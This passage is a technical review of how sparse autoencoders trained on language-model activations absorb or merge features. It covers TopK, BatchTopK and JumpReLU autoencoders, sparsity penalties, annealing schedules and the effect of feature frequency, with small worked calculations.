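At k = 5, all five latents may fire on every input, so k no longer restricts anything. Letting more latents fire than an input needs need not cause harm, because a latent with a negative value stays at zero anyway. But it allows degenerate solutions like the one with f1 − c·f2, which need an extra latent only on inputs with few features. BatchTopK avoids much of this problem by sharing its budget of active latents across the batch. TopK has a single correct k only if every input contains the same number of features, as in the test by Song and colleagues.

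### What the two-feature theorem leaves out

Theorem F.1 covers the smallest case, with two features, two latents, tied weights, no offsets and k = 1. It assumes that the true L0 is above 1. Co-occurring features don't guarantee this, contrary to the claim made with the theorem. If f1 fires alone on 10% of inputs and both features fire on another 10%, the true L0 is 0.3. TopK still has to leave out a feature when both fire, so the incentive to merge remains.

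In the theorem's main example, described earlier, mixing some f2 into the first latent reduces the error from 0.4 to 0.154. The lowest possible error with the second latent fixed at f2 is about 0.153.

In that solution, the f2 latent never fires. When both features are present, the mixed latent's activation is about 1.39 and the f2 latent's is only 1, so the mixed latent is always selected. When f1 is alone, the f2 latent's activation is 0. The autoencoder is in effect using one latent for two features, which is hedging.

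The proof doesn't consider the merged dictionary from the earlier example, f1 and (f1 + f2)/√2, which does better. The values below are also not in the paper:

| Input | Value of f1 latent | Value of merged latent | Latent that fires | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 alone | 1 | 0.71 | f1 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1.41 | merged | 0 |

Tied weights rule out this pair under L1. But with k = 1, the selection step keeps the parent's latent from firing whenever the child is present, so absorption doesn't need the usual negative component along the child's direction in the parent latent's encoder.

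The advantage doesn't depend on perfectly equal magnitudes. If they vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.15, the merged pair's error rises to only about 0.009. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* adds exactly this much variation to its data to prevent absorption, but that would make little difference to the choice between these two dictionaries. The advantage also doesn't require f2 to be a strict child. When f2 fires alone, the merged latent recovers only half of f2's squared magnitude, but the merged pair still has a lower error than separate latents as long as f2 appears alone less than twice as often as it appears with f1.

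Training would probably favour the absorbed pair over the hedged one. If the latents start out separate and magnitudes vary slightly, each latent fires on about half of the inputs that contain both features, so training pushes each to tilt towards the other's feature. Tilting makes the f1 latent worse on inputs with f1 alone. The f2 latent doesn't have this problem because f2 never appears alone, so it should tilt faster and, as it does, fire on more of the shared inputs. A budget of 1 does reward merging, as Theorem F.1 states, but the theorem's example understates the reward and shows the less likely kind of merging.

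### Estimating the right budget from the decoder

For a language model, nobody knows the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose finding it by training autoencoders with different budgets and measuring how much their decoder directions overlap. Their measure, c_dec, is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents:

c_dec = average of |cos(l_i, l_j)| over all pairs i < j

If several latents contain the same extra feature, they point in slightly similar directions. Suppose latent i contains a share γ_i of a feature g that has no latent of its own, and everything else is at right angles. The cosine similarity between two such latents is γ_i·γ_j, so two shares of 0.2 give 0.04, compared with zero in a correct dictionary of orthogonal features. On the 50-feature data, c_dec was lowest at about the true L0, and this remained roughly true when the features had to overlap because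 they were squeezed into 40 dimensions.

Like the overlap penalties, the measure can't distinguish the diagonal latents in the experiment by Anders and colleagues from the planted features, a limitation the proof doesn't cover.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1b. In both models, c_dec rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Performance peaked at about the same L0 on more than 100 *sparse probing* tasks, which test how well a classifier can recognise a concept from only a few latents. Good probing performance doesn't prove that the latents match the model's features, but c_dec is computed without labels, so the agreement provides some independent support.

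If 200 is about right, many published autoencoders have too small a budget. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that most of the openly available ones they examined had an L0 below 100. The L0 of 70 in Korznikov and colleagues' comparison would also be too low. The budget of 230 that Zhu and colleagues used on Gemma-2-2b would be roughly sufficient if the layers are similar.

The estimate is imprecise. On layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b, c_dec hardly changed across a wide range of higher L0 values that included its minimum. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore recommend using c_dec mainly to rule out budgets that are clearly too small, and combining it with probing where labelled data exist. Its baseline in a real model is also above zero, since random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.017.

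There may also be no single correct budget for a BatchTopK autoencoder. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how strongly each latent's decoder direction projected onto arbitrary inputs. Latents that mix many features should project onto more inputs, giving a wider spread of values around zero. The spread was narrower at an L0 of 750 than at 200, but a second group of large projections had appeared. They suspect that some latents had become cleaner while others fired too often and mixed features. BatchTopK applies the same threshold to every latent, so a budget that suits one feature may be too small or too large for others.

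## JumpReLU with an L0 penalty

JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and replaces the budget of active latents with a penalty on their number. Tests on planted features show how it behaves when features are correlated, but not when they form a strict hierarchy.

### How training adjusts a threshold

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced JumpReLU autoencoders to fix a problem with ReLU. Let u again be the number the encoder computes for a latent before the activation function. When the latent's feature is absent, u is usually low but not always negative, so a ReLU latent sometimes fires by mistake. A more negative encoder offset prevents these mistakes, but it also makes every correct activation too small. JumpReLU's threshold θ avoids this trade-off because any u above it passes through unchanged.

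The difficulty is training θ. On a single input, a tiny change in θ almost never moves u from one side of the threshold to the other, so neither the reconstruction error nor the L0 penalty changes, and the gradient is zero. The average over many inputs does change, because a slightly higher threshold turns the latent off on the few inputs where u was only just above it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that the slope of the average loss is

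(B − λ) · p(θ)

Here p(θ) is the density of u at the threshold, and B is the average reduction in squared error when the latent fires on inputs at the threshold. If B is smaller than λ, firing on these inputs isn't worth the penalty, and training raises θ. When a single latent represents a feature, firing at strength θ removes θ² from the error, so the threshold settles at √λ. (The earlier value of √(2λ) came from halving the squared error.)

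The training code estimates this slope using only inputs for which u lies in a narrow window around θ, whose width ε is called the *bandwidth*. Inside the window, the code substitutes −θ/ε for the activation's derivative with respect to the threshold and −1/ε for the penalty's. Outside it, both are zero. Narrowing the window makes the estimates noisier because fewer inputs fall inside it, and widening it makes them more biased because it includes inputs too far from the threshold.

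In this design, the L0 penalty trains only the thresholds. The encoder and decoder weights receive gradients from the reconstruction error alone, as they do in TopK.

### Anthropic's version

Anthropic kept the thresholds and the pseudo-gradient but replaced the L0 penalty with the tanh penalty described earlier. Because tanh has a nonzero gradient, the penalty trains the encoder and the lengths of the decoder columns as well as the thresholds. In the published formulas, the pseudo-gradient applies only to the threshold, and the other parameters receive the ordinary gradient of tanh whenever a latent fires, although Anthropic describes the gradient as flowing through the pseudo-gradient to all parameters.

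| | Original version | Anthropic's version |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on an active latent | 1 | tanh(4 × activation × column length) |
| What the penalty trains | thresholds | thresholds, encoder and decoder lengths |
| Bandwidth | 0.001 | 2 |
| Typical length of an input | 1 | square root of its number of dimensions |

The raw bandwidths overstate the difference between the two versions because their inputs have different scales. For Gemma-2-2b, the typical input length in Anthropic's version would be 48, so its window is about 40 times as wide relative to the input, although the raw bandwidth is 2,000 times as large.

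The two versions also behave differently in training. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a companion post to *Sparse but Wrong*, reports that the original version needs about two billion training tokens and that changing λ seems to have no effect for roughly the first billion. Its author never got the original version to work on synthetic data, but Anthropic's version worked there and responded to λ much sooner.

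The post doesn't explain the difference, but the reason may be that thresholds change slowly under the original settings. They start at 0.001, so at first only inputs with u between 0.0005 and 0.0015 affect them. Training also adjusts the logarithm of each threshold, with a learning rate of 0.00007. Even with a steady gradient, a tenfold increase would take about 33,000 steps, or 135 million tokens at the batch size that Rajamanoharan and colleagues used.

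### Correlated features and a stable L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU autoencoders with Anthropic's tanh penalty on their 50 correlated features, using a range of penalty strengths (λ). L0 stayed near the true value of 11 over a wide range of λ rather than changing in proportion to it, although nothing in the loss specifies that number. Decoder directions also overlapped least when L0 was near 11, as they did for BatchTopK.

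This is likely because moving away from the true L0 in either direction raises the loss. A higher L0 adds to the penalty without improving the reconstruction. For example, the degenerate dictionary with f1 − c·f2 needs two latents when f1 appears alone, so any positive penalty favours the correct dictionary. BatchTopK with a large k doesn't favour the correct dictionary in this way, because extra active latents within the limit don't add to the loss.

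A lower L0 usually harms the reconstruction. Suppose two features have magnitude 1, and a single latent replaces two active ones whenever both appear. This saves λ on each joint appearance, but the latent's direction no longer matches f2 when f2 appears alone. Let r be the number of times f2 appears alone for each time it appears with f1. With the best direction for the merged latent, an exact L0 penalty favours merging only if

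λ > 1 + r/2 − √(1 + r²/4)

This condition is calculated for a dictionary with one latent per feature and is not in the paper.

| Pair of features | f2 alone | Both | Merging lowers the loss if λ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict hierarchy | 0% | 40% | 0 |
| Near-hierarchy | 5% | 40% | 0.06 |
| Correlation of 0.4, each on 40% of inputs | 14.4% | 25.6% | 0.24 |
| Independent, each on 40% of inputs | 24% | 16% | 0.50 |
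| Independent, each on 20% of inputs | 16% | 4% | 0.76 |

A weak L0 penalty therefore leaves most correlated pairs separate. Under L1, by contrast, f2's latent tilts slightly towards f1 at any positive λ. The tanh penalty behaves much like L0 here because it barely depends on the size of strong activations.

A stable L0 is also easy to achieve on this data. If magnitudes vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.15, as the earlier companion post states, only about 0.4% of them fall below 0.6. Under an exact L0 penalty, raising λ from 0.09 to 0.36 would move a threshold from 0.3 to 0.6 and turn off almost nothing. Real activations may not have such a clear gap between absent and present features.

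The evidence that these autoencoders recovered the features is also indirect. For JumpReLU, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report L0 and decoder overlap, but not the similarity between each latent and the planted features. With 50 randomly correlated features, low overlap at the right L0 makes recovery likely.

### The strict hierarchy

This experiment doesn't test the case in the first row of the table. With fixed magnitudes, absorption doesn't harm the reconstruction in that case, so any positive L0 penalty favours absorption.

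Whether training finds the absorbed dictionary is less certain, because the penalties differ in how they change along the way. Let δ again be the degree of absorption, with every decoder column at length one. On an input with both features, the penalties are:

| δ | L1 | tanh | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.45 | 1.38 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1 |

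The tanh penalty falls throughout the move away from separate latents, as L1 does, but its initial slope is only about half a percent of L1's, so an autoencoder that has already found the separate latents might keep them for a long time. Exact L0 doesn't fall until the last step of that move.

Thresholds could still complete an absorption that began for another reason. Early in training, the child's latent might take on part of the parent's direction, because the parent is present whenever the child's latent fires. The parent's latent then only has to supply the remaining 1 − δ on those inputs, which reduces the squared error by (1 − δ)². If this reduction is less than λ, a threshold that turns the parent's latent off lowers the loss. In the partial absorption described earlier, the parent's latent fired at 0.22, so under an L0 penalty with λ above about 0.05, turning it off would lower the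 loss.

A stable L0 would not protect against absorption. According to the post on Anthropic's method, L1 autoencoders return to the true L0 of synthetic data even more consistently than JumpReLU ones, yet L1 produced full absorption when the four planted features included a parent and child. In that dataset, the true L0 is 0.40 and the absorbed dictionary has an L0 of 0.35. A JumpReLU autoencoder could settle at 0.35 over a wide range of penalties, and someone who didn't know the true features might mistake that for the true L0.

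Training JumpReLU on those four features would be a simple test. *A is for Absorption* describes the experiment for L1, and *Sparse but Wrong* uses JumpReLU only on the correlated features. *SynthSAEBench* can also include hierarchies, but the effect of one parent and one child is harder to isolate in a dataset that also contains many correlations. A useful run would compare the L0 and tanh penalties at several strengths. Starting some autoencoders from the correct dictionary could show whether that dictionary has a higher loss than the learned one or whether training fails to reach it.

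A different penalty might remove the incentive. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also trained JumpReLU autoencoders towards a chosen L0, with the penalty

λ · (L0 on the input / target − 1)²

On Gemma 2 9B, this produced L0 values close to the targets. In the example with f1 and f2, the true L0 is 1.2. If the target is also 1.2 and λ = 1, the penalty on an input with both features is 0.44 with separate latents and 0.03 with merged ones, so absorption still lowers the loss. A penalty on the average L0 over a batch would favour separate latents, because it would be zero for them and 0.11 for merged ones. However, the merged dictionary could still reach the target by activating latents unnecessarily, and the user would have to know the true L0.

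### Absorption in Gemma Scope

DeepMind trained Gemma Scope with the original L0 penalty, so the absorption that Chanin and colleagues found throughout Gemma Scope is evidence about that penalty. Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents on layers 0 to 17 of Gemma-2-2b, and found no clear trend across layers. Later layers were unsuitable for the measurement because the model had already moved the letter information to another token, so removing a latent from the original token had little effect on the answer.

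Absorption was more common in autoencoders with a lower L0 and in wider ones. The effect of L0 fits the calculation above. A stronger penalty makes merging reduce the total loss even when it harms the reconstruction. Merging can harm the reconstruction in a real model when the strength of a letter feature varies from word to word.

Part of the trend could come from the measurement, though, because it misses partial absorption. At a higher L0, thresholds let more weak activations through, so a letter latent that would otherwise be inactive may activate weakly, and the token no longer counts as absorbed.

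A higher L0 also didn't always improve the letter latents. Chanin and colleagues scored each latent by F1, which combines precision and recall. The average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, well below the 200 or so suggested by decoder overlap. They warned against treating these values as optimal, because the best L0 varied between letters.

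### JumpReLU and BatchTopK on the same layer

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared JumpReLU (again with the tanh penalty) and BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. They trained each autoencoder on a billion tokens, then measured its decoder overlap and its sparse probing performance with 16 latents.

At low L0, the two methods performed similarly, with high overlap and poor probing scores. Overlap was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. Above those values, JumpReLU's overlap rose much less than BatchTopK's, and its probing scores fell less. The difference in probing was modest in absolute terms, since both methods scored roughly between 0.78 and 0.84.

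Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect the difference arises because JumpReLU can keep each latent's threshold near a suitable value, while BatchTopK's shared threshold can't suit every feature. In support of this, the thresholds of JumpReLU latents varied more as L0 rose.

The average JumpReLU threshold also rose with L0, which is surprising because a higher threshold should make a latent fire less often. The average encoder offset rose as well, which makes latents fire more often. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the thresholds partly compensate for this. BatchTopK's shared threshold fell as L0 rose, as expected.

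BatchTopK latents do have a way to adjust individually. If w · x is the encoder's output before its offset b, and τ is the shared threshold, a latent fires when

w · x > τ − b

Lowering b by 0.1 therefore changes when the latent fires in the same way as raising its threshold by 0.1. But it also makes every activation 0.1 smaller, which creates a tradeoff between firing on the right inputs and activating at the right strength, the same problem that JumpReLU solved for ReLU. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that BatchTopK's encoder offsets varied much more than JumpReLU's, as one would expect if the offsets were partly acting as thresholds.

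The penalty itself could also explain the result. At an L0 of 2,000, a BatchTopK latent can fire within the limit without penalty, whereas JumpReLU still penalises each activation slightly. JumpReLU's penalty therefore favours dictionaries without unnecessary activity. The two methods also had different learning rates and rules for decoder column length. Training JumpReLU with a single shared threshold and the same tanh penalty would show how much the individual thresholds matter, but the paper doesn't include such a run.

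The comparison also did not measure absorption, and sparse probing can miss it. A classifier for "starts with S" that uses 16 latents could combine the main S latent with the latent for "short" and recover some of the words that the main latent misses. Zhu and colleagues measured absorption directly and found small differences between JumpReLU and TopK, which gives little reason to expect that individual thresholds prevent it.

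## Changing the penalty or the budget during training

The incentives calculated so far assume that the penalty or budget stays fixed throughout training. Many researchers change these settings during training, which is known as annealing. They may raise the penalty's strength λ from zero, change the penalty's shape, or change the number of latents that may fire. Different dictionaries then minimise the loss at different times, so the result could depend on how the settings changed as well as on the final setting.

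### Raising the penalty's strength from zero

A common schedule is a *warm-up*, in which λ starts at zero and rises to its final value. In *SAEBench*, a benchmark of over 200 autoencoders, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) raised λ over the first 5,000 steps, about 2% of training (500 million tokens in batches of 2,048). *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses the same warm-up at the same scale. For their JumpReLU autoencoders on Gemma-2-2b, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised λ over the first 100 million of a billion tokens, so that the penalty would stay fixed for most of training. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead raises λ over the whole run.

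Under L1, the length of the warm-up matters because a stronger penalty causes more mixing. When the warm-up lasts for the whole run, the final λ applies only at the last step. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, the learning rate falls to zero over the same period. Three quarters of the way through, λ has reached 75% of its final value, but the learning rate has fallen to about a sixth of its peak. The learned dictionary may therefore reflect a somewhat weaker penalty than the final λ.

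A warm-up starts training with no sparsity penalty and then increases it gradually. *SAEBench* can't show whether this reduces merging, because all its penalty-trained autoencoders used the same warm-up. The clearest evidence on whether it matters if training starts out more or less sparse than it ends comes from changing a budget.

### Reaching the right budget from above or below

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained two BatchTopK autoencoders on their 50 correlated features, whose true L0 is 11. One started with a budget of 20 and the other with 2. In both, the budget moved linearly to 11 over the first 25,000 steps and stayed there for the last 5,000.

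The autoencoder that started with a budget of 20 ended with the true features. The one that started at 2 still had many incorrect latents, even though its final budget was the same.

The damage from a large budget therefore seems easier to repair. A constant budget of 18 left some latents mixed, but lowering the budget from 20 to 11 left none mixed. As the budget falls, it no longer allows the extra latents that a degenerate dictionary, such as the one with f1 − c·f2, needs. The error of that dictionary rises, and training can lower the error by moving away from it.

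A budget that is too small rewards merging, whereas one that is too large doesn't favour any particular wrong dictionary. (The paper says here that merged latents reach a "higher" error, but its measurements show a lower one.) Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that merged latents form a local minimum that is hard to leave even after the budget is corrected.

A slight mixture wouldn't be a local minimum on its own. Suppose the latent for f1 contains a share γ of f0, and f0 also has its own latent. If the budget is large enough, the autoencoder can still exactly reconstruct inputs that contain both features, because f0's latent supplies the remaining 1 − γ. Inputs with f1 but not f0 have an error of γ², which falls as γ does. Training should therefore gradually remove a small share of f0 from f1's latent.

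The latents that stayed wrong probably needed a larger rearrangement. If f0 has lost its latent, for example, another latent has to switch to it from a different feature, which may raise the error at first. The paper doesn't test this explanation. The budget had been too small for five sixths of the run, and the paper doesn't include a run with a longer final stage, which would show whether the latents were stuck or just slow to recover.

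Other schedules also lower the budget. *Specialization after Generalization* (2025) reduces a TopK budget from 128 to 16 over 10,000 steps, as one of several techniques for getting meaningful latents without too many inactive ones. *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* (2026) reduces it from 500 to 50 on a cosine schedule. Both start above the final budget, which is safer than starting below it, but this doesn't help if the final budget is below the true L0.

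### Searching for the right L0 during training

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried to find the true L0 automatically during training by adjusting the budget towards the value that minimises decoder overlap (c_dec). The search has to start with too large a budget and lower it, because even a temporary drop below the true L0 could leave latents merged.

The procedure changes the budget by a small amount δ, trains for 100 steps and estimates the slope of c_dec:

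slope = (new c_dec − old c_dec) / δ

It averages c_dec over the last ten steps to reduce noise, then passes the slope to Adam, a standard optimiser, which sets the next budget.

Above the true L0, c_dec is almost flat, so the search could stop too early. The procedure therefore adds a bias towards lower budgets, equal to 10% of the slope's size. This is too small to reverse the slope's sign, but it keeps the budget moving down when the estimates are mostly noise. (The published formula subtracts the bias, which would push the budget up under ordinary gradient descent, so the sign is probably a misprint.)

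The search worked very well on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. The starting budget, the bias, the optimiser's learning rate and the limits on δ all had a large effect. Because c_dec takes many steps to respond to a new budget, the search can continue downwards after it should have stopped. The slope near the true L0 is also shallow, which makes it easy to go too far. If the search does go too far, merged latents may remain even after the budget rises again.

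A simpler method adjusts λ to reach an L0 chosen by the user. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso multiply λ by a factor that depends on the gap between the measured L0 and the target, and dampen the adjustment according to how fast L0 is changing. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) raises λ when the average L1 norm is above a target and lowers it otherwise. These methods make it easier to compare autoencoders at the same sparsity, but they don't determine which target is right.

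### Lowering the exponent of the penalty

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, introduced a schedule that changes the shape of the penalty. They called it *p-annealing*. The penalty is

λ Σ z_i^p

The Lp penalty equals L1 at p = 1 and approaches L0 as p approaches 0. During training, p stayed at 1 for the first 10,000 steps and then fell linearly to 0.2 at the end, after about 36,600 steps. Training didn't start with a low p because, in early experiments, that made it more likely to get stuck in a local minimum.

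Lowering p also changes the size of the penalty. An activation of 0.01 adds 0.01 to the sum at p = 1 but about 0.40 at p = 0.2. With a constant λ, the penalty was much too weak early in training. They therefore rescaled λ whenever p changed, to keep the total penalty on recent activations the same before and after the change.

The effect on merging can be calculated for two features at right angles with equal magnitude a. Separate latents have a total penalty of 2a^p. A combined latent fires at √2·a and has a penalty of 2^(p/2)·a^p. The combined latent's share of the separate cost is therefore

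2^(p/2 − 1)

whatever the magnitude. The table also includes the best activation for a single feature of magnitude 1 when λ = 0.2, and the average saving in the earlier example where f1 fires alone on 40% of inputs and with f2 on another 40%.

| p | Best activation | Combined penalty as a share of separate | Average saving from merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 27% |
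| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 31% |
| near 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 33% |

So p-annealing reduces shrinkage but increases the relative reward for merging. Rescaling λ doesn't cancel this increase. If every feature has magnitude 1 and its own latent, the sum of z^p is the same for every p, so rescaling leaves λ unchanged. Merging then reduces the penalty on an input with both features by 0.59λ at p = 1 and by 0.93λ at p = 0.2.

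When f2 fires alone on 5% of inputs, L1 causes a slight tilt towards f1, which a lower p reduces. For activations near 1, the tilt lowers the penalty by an amount proportional to p, so the best small tilt is about 4pλ instead of 4λ. Lowering p from 1 to 0.2 therefore reduces the tilt by 80%.

### Tests of p-annealing on board games

Karvonen and colleagues tested p-annealing on language models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games. The board provides known concepts, such as "there is a knight on f3". To compute the *coverage* score, they find the latent that best detects each concept and average the resulting F1 scores. The *board reconstruction* score measures how well the position can be recovered from latents that detect a piece on a particular square with at least 95% precision.

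Autoencoders trained with p-annealing consistently had better coverage than those trained with a constant L1 penalty. They performed about as well as gated autoencoders, which need 50% more computation per forward pass, and reduced shrinkage by a similar amount. In some cases, though, the gated autoencoders preserved more of the language model's performance.

The experiments contained no planted features, so they couldn't measure merging directly. But pieces occur together in real chess games, and many latents detected configurations, such as a white pawn on e4 with a white knight on f3. Such a latent might merge two features, or the language model might itself have a feature for the configuration.

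Board reconstruction doesn't penalise configuration latents, because a latent that fires only when both pieces are present detects each piece with perfect precision. Coverage does penalise them, because they miss boards with only one of the pieces. If the latent fires on 40% of the boards with the knight, for example, its F1 score for the knight is 0.57. The improvement in coverage is therefore weak evidence of less merging. Comparing how many configuration latents each penalty produced would give more direct evidence, but the paper doesn't do this.

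### Absorption after p-annealing

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues measured absorption in autoencoders with about 65,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. Those trained with p-annealing consistently had less absorption than gated ones, and those trained with ReLU and L1 had the most. However, at an L0 below 100, p-annealing preserved less of the language model's performance than any other method except ReLU.

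This isn't what we would expect from the reward for complete merging, since that reward is greater at a low p than under L1, and gated autoencoders still have an L1 penalty on their gates. Shrinkage doesn't explain the difference well either, because p-annealing and gating reduced shrinkage by similar amounts in the board games.

Partial absorption might explain it. The *SAEBench* score measures how much of a first-letter direction comes from latents other than the main ones for that letter, including when the main latents still fire weakly. A low p reduces the incentive for the slight tilts that can produce partial absorption. But the benchmark combines partial and complete absorption in one score, so it can't confirm this explanation.

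The benchmark also doesn't isolate the effect of lowering p gradually, because it doesn't include an autoencoder trained at p = 0.2 from the beginning. Training with p-annealing on a planted parent and child would be a more direct test. If shrinkage causes absorption, p-annealing should reduce it, whereas the reward for complete merging would make absorption more likely.

### Why the final setting still matters

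A good schedule can keep training away from a bad starting point, but it can't change which dictionary has the lowest loss at the end. In the five-feature model of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, a budget of 1.8 produced merged latents even when training started from a correct dictionary, so slowly lowering the budget to 1.8 should also produce them.

With a penalty, the best dictionary depends on the final λ. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calculates at what λ the best dictionary changes for a family of related features under an L0 penalty. Each child's direction is a shared parent direction plus its own component of length α. These components are orthogonal to one another and to the parent direction.

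When k children are active, separate latents reconstruct the input exactly and have a penalty of λk. A single latent along the parent direction has a penalty of only λ, but it misses the children's individual parts, which adds α²k to the squared error. For two or more active children, the single latent therefore has a lower loss when

λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With α = 0.5, the loss favours a shared latent over separate ones once λ exceeds 0.5 for two active children, or 0.375 for three. If λ rises from 0 to 0.4 during training, the loss favours separate latents in both cases at first, but favours the shared latent for three active children by the end. Zhang and colleagues call this absorption, but it is closer to merging, because one latent represents several children and no separate parent latent stops firing.

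Their main check agreed with the formula to within 15% in all 30 settings, but it compared the calculated losses of the two dictionaries and didn't involve training. When they trained TopK autoencoders, the switch occurred within one budget step of the prediction in 12 of 16 settings.

In a strict hierarchy with fixed magnitudes, any positive λ favours absorption, however gradually λ is increased. Ending training with λ = 0 would remove the penalty's reward for merging. Earlier work cited by Karvonen and colleagues used a final stage without a penalty to correct shrinkage. Such a stage should also reduce the slight tilt that appears when f2 sometimes fires alone, because without the penalty the tilt only adds error. It wouldn't necessarily undo absorption in a strict hierarchy, because the loss without the penalty would favour neither dictionary.

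## Feature frequency and dictionary width as causes

Feature frequency mostly changes how much there is to gain from merging, whereas a shortage of latents can cause merging even without a sparsity constraint. Neither frequency nor the number of latents depends on the penalty or the sparsity budget, so if either explained merging, a better activation function would help little.

### Firing rate, joint firing and correlation

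A feature's firing rate p is the share of inputs on which it is active. The joint rate p12 is the share on which two features are both active. Their correlation ρ measures how far the joint rate is from what chance would produce:

p12 = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2))

Two independent features that each fire on 40% of inputs fire together on 16% of them. This is more than seven times as often as two features with a correlation of 0.4 that each fire on 5% of inputs, which fire together on about 2%.

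If a suitable combined latent is available, merging lowers the sparsity penalty only on inputs where both features are active. The average saving is therefore

p12 × (saving on one joint appearance)

When two orthogonal features of magnitude 1 appear together, merging them saves 0.59λ under L1, λ under L0 and almost exactly λ under tanh. The incentive to merge is this saving, which depends on the penalty, multiplied by p12, the frequency with which the two features appear together. It is small for a rare pair, but zero only if the features never coincide. In the proof by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, the incentive under a TopK budget is also a probability times an average gain, although a decoder offset replaces the joint rate with a covariance.

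A small incentive doesn't make merging unlikely, because merging a rare feature also adds less reconstruction error. The merged latent reconstructs f2 badly when f2 appears alone, which happens less often if f2 is rare. Making every combination of the two features ten times rarer divides both the reduction in the sparsity penalty and the added reconstruction error by ten, so the best dictionary stays the same. Merging depends instead on the fraction of a feature's appearances that it shares with the other feature. The last column below applies the earlier condition for an L0 penalty, which depends only on that fraction.

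| Firing rate of each feature | Correlation | Both fire | L0 penalty saved | Merging lowers the loss if λ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 16% | 0.16λ | 0.50 |
| 40% | 0.4 | 25.6% | 0.26λ | 0.24 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.25% | 0.003λ | 0.95 |
| 5% | 0.4 | 2.15% | 0.02λ | 0.46 |

At a fixed correlation, rarer features need a stronger penalty before merging lowers the loss. With a correlation of 0.4, a feature shares 64% of its appearances with the other feature at the higher firing rate and 43% at the lower one. But in a strict hierarchy, the child shares all of its appearances with the parent however rare it is, and any positive λ favours absorption. The threshold that Zhang and colleagues derived for families of related features doesn't contain a firing probability either. In their generator, the probability only affects how many children are usually active at once.

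Frequency also limits negative mixing. Two features that each fire on 5% of inputs can't have a correlation below about −0.05, even if they never coincide. If a latent fires only with its own feature, a negative component of a second feature mainly cancels the amount of that second feature that the decoder offset wrongly adds. That amount is at most about the second feature's firing rate. Larger negative components should therefore come from common features. The negative "Harry Potter" component in a latent for French poetry should be tiny, because Harry Potter is rare in ordinary text.

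### Which features suffer most

In the 50-feature model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso noticed that a budget of 5 damaged the latents for frequent features most. They based this on a plot of cosine similarities and did not report a score for each feature.

The calculation for small tilts would suggest the opposite. If the budget is only slightly too small, the latent for feature i should tilt towards feature j roughly in proportion to P(j | i) − P(j). For example, a frequent feature might fire 34.5% of the time and a rare one 5% of the time, with a correlation of 0.1. The probability of the frequent feature then rises from 34.5% to about 55% when the rare one fires, but the probability of the rare feature rises only from 5% to 8% when the frequent one fires. The rare feature's latent should therefore tilt about seven times as much towards the frequent feature as the frequent feature's latent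 tilts towards the rare one.

A budget of 5 is much too small, since it leaves out more than half of all feature appearances. Frequent features account for most of the resulting error, so training may reduce error most by rearranging their latents. Nobody has tested this explanation. Frequent features also co-occur more often in this model, so the model can't separate the effect of how often a feature appears from the effect of how often it appears with others.

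Rare features are more likely to end up without a latent. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with as many latents as features and a target L0 equal to the true value of 20. When firing rates were constant, TopK recovered almost all the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders recovered almost none, despite explaining 67% to 73% of the variance. When firing rates varied, TopK again did best, but every method found only the most frequent features.

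Some of this loss may have causes other than merging. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) measures recovery by frequency for 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Techniques for reviving inactive latents improved recovery even among the rarest features, which suggests that some rare features were missing because latents had stopped firing. The paper's own training method, BeFOND, improved recovery further in all five frequency bands. These frequency results come from only one random seed.

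*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) varies the sparsity of all the planted features together and finds that full recovery generally fails unless they are extremely sparse. One possible reason is that sparser features overlap less. If independent features fire half as often, any two of them fire together a quarter as often, so each appears without the other on a larger share of its inputs.

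### Experiments that separate frequency from dependence

The cleanest comparisons keep frequency fixed and change how features depend on each other. In *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, the child feature fired on 5% of inputs in both runs, but absorption appeared only when the child could not fire without its parent. In the five-feature BatchTopK model, every feature fired on 40% of inputs, and merging disappeared when the correlation between features was zero. A particular firing rate is therefore not enough to cause absorption or merging.

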